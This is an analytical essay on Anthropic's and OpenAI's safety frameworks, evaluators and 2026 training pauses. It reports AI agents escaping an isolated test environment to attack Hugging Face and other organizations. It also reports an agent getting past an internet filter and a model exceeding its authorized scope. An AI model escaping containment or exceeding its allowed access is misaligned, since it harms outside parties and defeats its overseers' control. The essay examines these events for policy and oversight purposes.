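Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". The company had encouraged that impression by telling the British government that the promise to pause was perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy, and it was still using the words "public commitment" in 2025.

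A commenter under Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he could not follow the Sirens. According to the commenter, some had also said that the company would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. The commenter recalled telling them that such protection was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the rule rather than pause, but added that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent. This is one critic's recollection, but it is consistent with Karnofsky's account of the impression the policy gave.

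Second, Karnofsky argues that rigid promises led to poor decisions. He saw no quick way to meet the level of security that the old policy required at the next thresholds, so declaring that a model had crossed one might have forced Anthropic to stop development for years. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also worries that the focus on stopping theft of model weights drew effort away from many small improvements to ordinary security.

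Karnofsky's testimony about the pressure is unusually valuable because it does not flatter his employer, but it supports more than one remedy. Anthropic reduced the pressure by removing the consequence of crossing a threshold. It could instead have kept the consequence and let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed. Karnofsky considered external review promising but risky, since the company would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer whom it had chosen and given confidential information. That concern is fair, but a company's staff are in an even worse position to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold when the answer could halt their work.

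Karnofsky's argument about timing is stronger. Anthropic could have kept the promise until it was about to become burdensome and then invoked the exception. He thought this would teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. By changing the policy earlier, Anthropic at least gave outsiders time to object. Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe any frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Events that summer tested this prediction.

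### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

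OpenAI halted some research that let models run code or use the internet. On August 7 it also paused internal work on Astra, then an unreleased model, until it could meet stricter security controls. On August 18 it said it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training through rewards for good results) that prepares models for release. It was also holding back its largest planned run of this training, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

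OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president for research and safety, said that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took (quoted in Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

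OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest run on August 28. It paused training again in September after an agent, according to the Press Trust of India, got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI confirmed that it held back models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that this slowed its releases.

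These delays were more expensive than publishing a framework, but the evidence about what caused them is mixed. The Astra pause is the one most clearly linked to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards during development. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and said that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

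But OpenAI had interpreted the same framework much more permissively in February. It released GPT-5.3-Codex at the "High" level and argued that some safeguards did not apply. By August it was pausing work because a model might have crossed a threshold. The higher rating explains part of the difference, and the attack on Hugging Face probably explains some of the rest.

The training pauses look more like a response to the incidents. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. If the old text had already required the new controls on training, the company would have had less need to rewrite it. OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move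 from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also required more evidence throughout training that the model behaved as intended.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff on other teams took over its subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, as OpenAI prepared to go public. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

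When Nathan Calvin of Encode criticized Anthropic that autumn, Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made. Mowshowitz reports that the list included strict biology filters, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The biology filters clearly came from the RSP. Anthropic's main public concern about Mythos was the model's ability to find flaws in software. Cyber operations had never been a formal threshold in the RSP, and version 3.0 had dropped the old policy's references to them. If Anthropic delayed Mythos because of its ability to find software flaws, the company acted on a risk that its framework did not cover.

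Karnofsky's prediction was therefore partly right. Developers did slow down, which he had thought unlikely, but the longest pauses followed incidents. Those pauses lasted weeks rather than the years he feared the old RSP might require.

### Outside evaluators

Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Altman said OpenAI would match this. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

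Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting company Accenture and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

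This is the strongest third-party verification that any frontier developer is known to have accepted. Still, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. The companies also choose their evaluators. Mowshowitz called the original pledge excellent but concluded that it had not fully held up in practice.

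The RSP had partly prepared for this, since Anthropic was running pilot reviews with METR before the summer's incidents. But version 3.0 required an external review only at a very high capability level. The wider access came after the incidents and a public argument about slowing down. During that argument, the White House accord also asked companies to use outside auditors or evaluators.

### How publicity changes a framework

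The attention a company draws by advertising a framework can change the framework's content, possibly by making its wording vaguer. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had thought, as many critics do, that loosening it later was dishonorable. This suggests that a company may promise less if it expects critics to hold it rigidly to a policy. But he says version 3.0 made fewer commitments because he had seen the effects of an overly rigid policy. Scientific uncertainty also favored looser wording. Anthropic had found its thresholds hard to apply and would probably have loosened some even without public attention.

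The law may add to this effect. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, including those under SB 53, separate from the RSP that it publicizes. Calvin called the compliance document weaker and said it contained nothing binding on models used only inside the company. Having two documents lets Anthropic write an ambitious policy without making every line enforceable, but readers of the RSP may not know which promises California can enforce. The state's ban on misleading statements could still apply to claims about either document.

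Developers may also move a threshold when a model gets close to it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its lower threshold for automated research but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework removed that threshold. Three months after that, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological weapons. The system card for Mythos 5, published two weeks after the revision, said that the model had not crossed it.

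These coincidences suggest a motive but do not prove one. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, a year before Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing what changed in May. Companies also discover badly drawn thresholds mainly by testing models close to them. An outside body could distinguish corrections from changes made for convenience if developers needed its approval for any change shortly before a launch, but neither company's framework requires this.

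Publicity could make a company reluctant to admit that it has crossed a threshold or broken a rule. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on risk assessments is the best evidence of this, though he says that Anthropic resisted it. Calvin also criticized a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked that statement back. However, as far as is publicly known, the company disclosed its lapses in 2024 and the break-ins in 2026 without outsiders having exposed them first. Outsiders may never learn of breaches that a company doesn't report, so the public record can make companies look more candid than they are.

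There is better evidence that making commitments public can make developers more careful. Anthropic's researchers had to build classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and many other teams had to make them work in products, handle customers' complaints and agree on exemptions. Karnofsky believes the company would not have protected against these risks as well without something very like the RSP. He also says staff who proposed loosening a safeguard were often reminded that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

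The commenter who challenged him replied that a determined person could still get past any model's protections in roughly ten hours, but admitted having spent only about five hours on the question. His claim and the commenter's can both be true, because a safeguard can be much better than it would otherwise have been and still be too weak to stop a serious attacker.

In its new Roadmap, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method that found ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. The target date was January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on October 6, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. A public deadline may have helped, although Anthropic chose a goal it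 thought achievable and graded the result itself.

Anthropic's promise to stop now appears in a less precise document. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is close to what Myers West understood the old RSP to promise. But the RSP named the abilities that would trigger a pause and the safeguards that would end it, and gave staff a way to report noncompliance, while the essay leaves all of that to the company's judgment.
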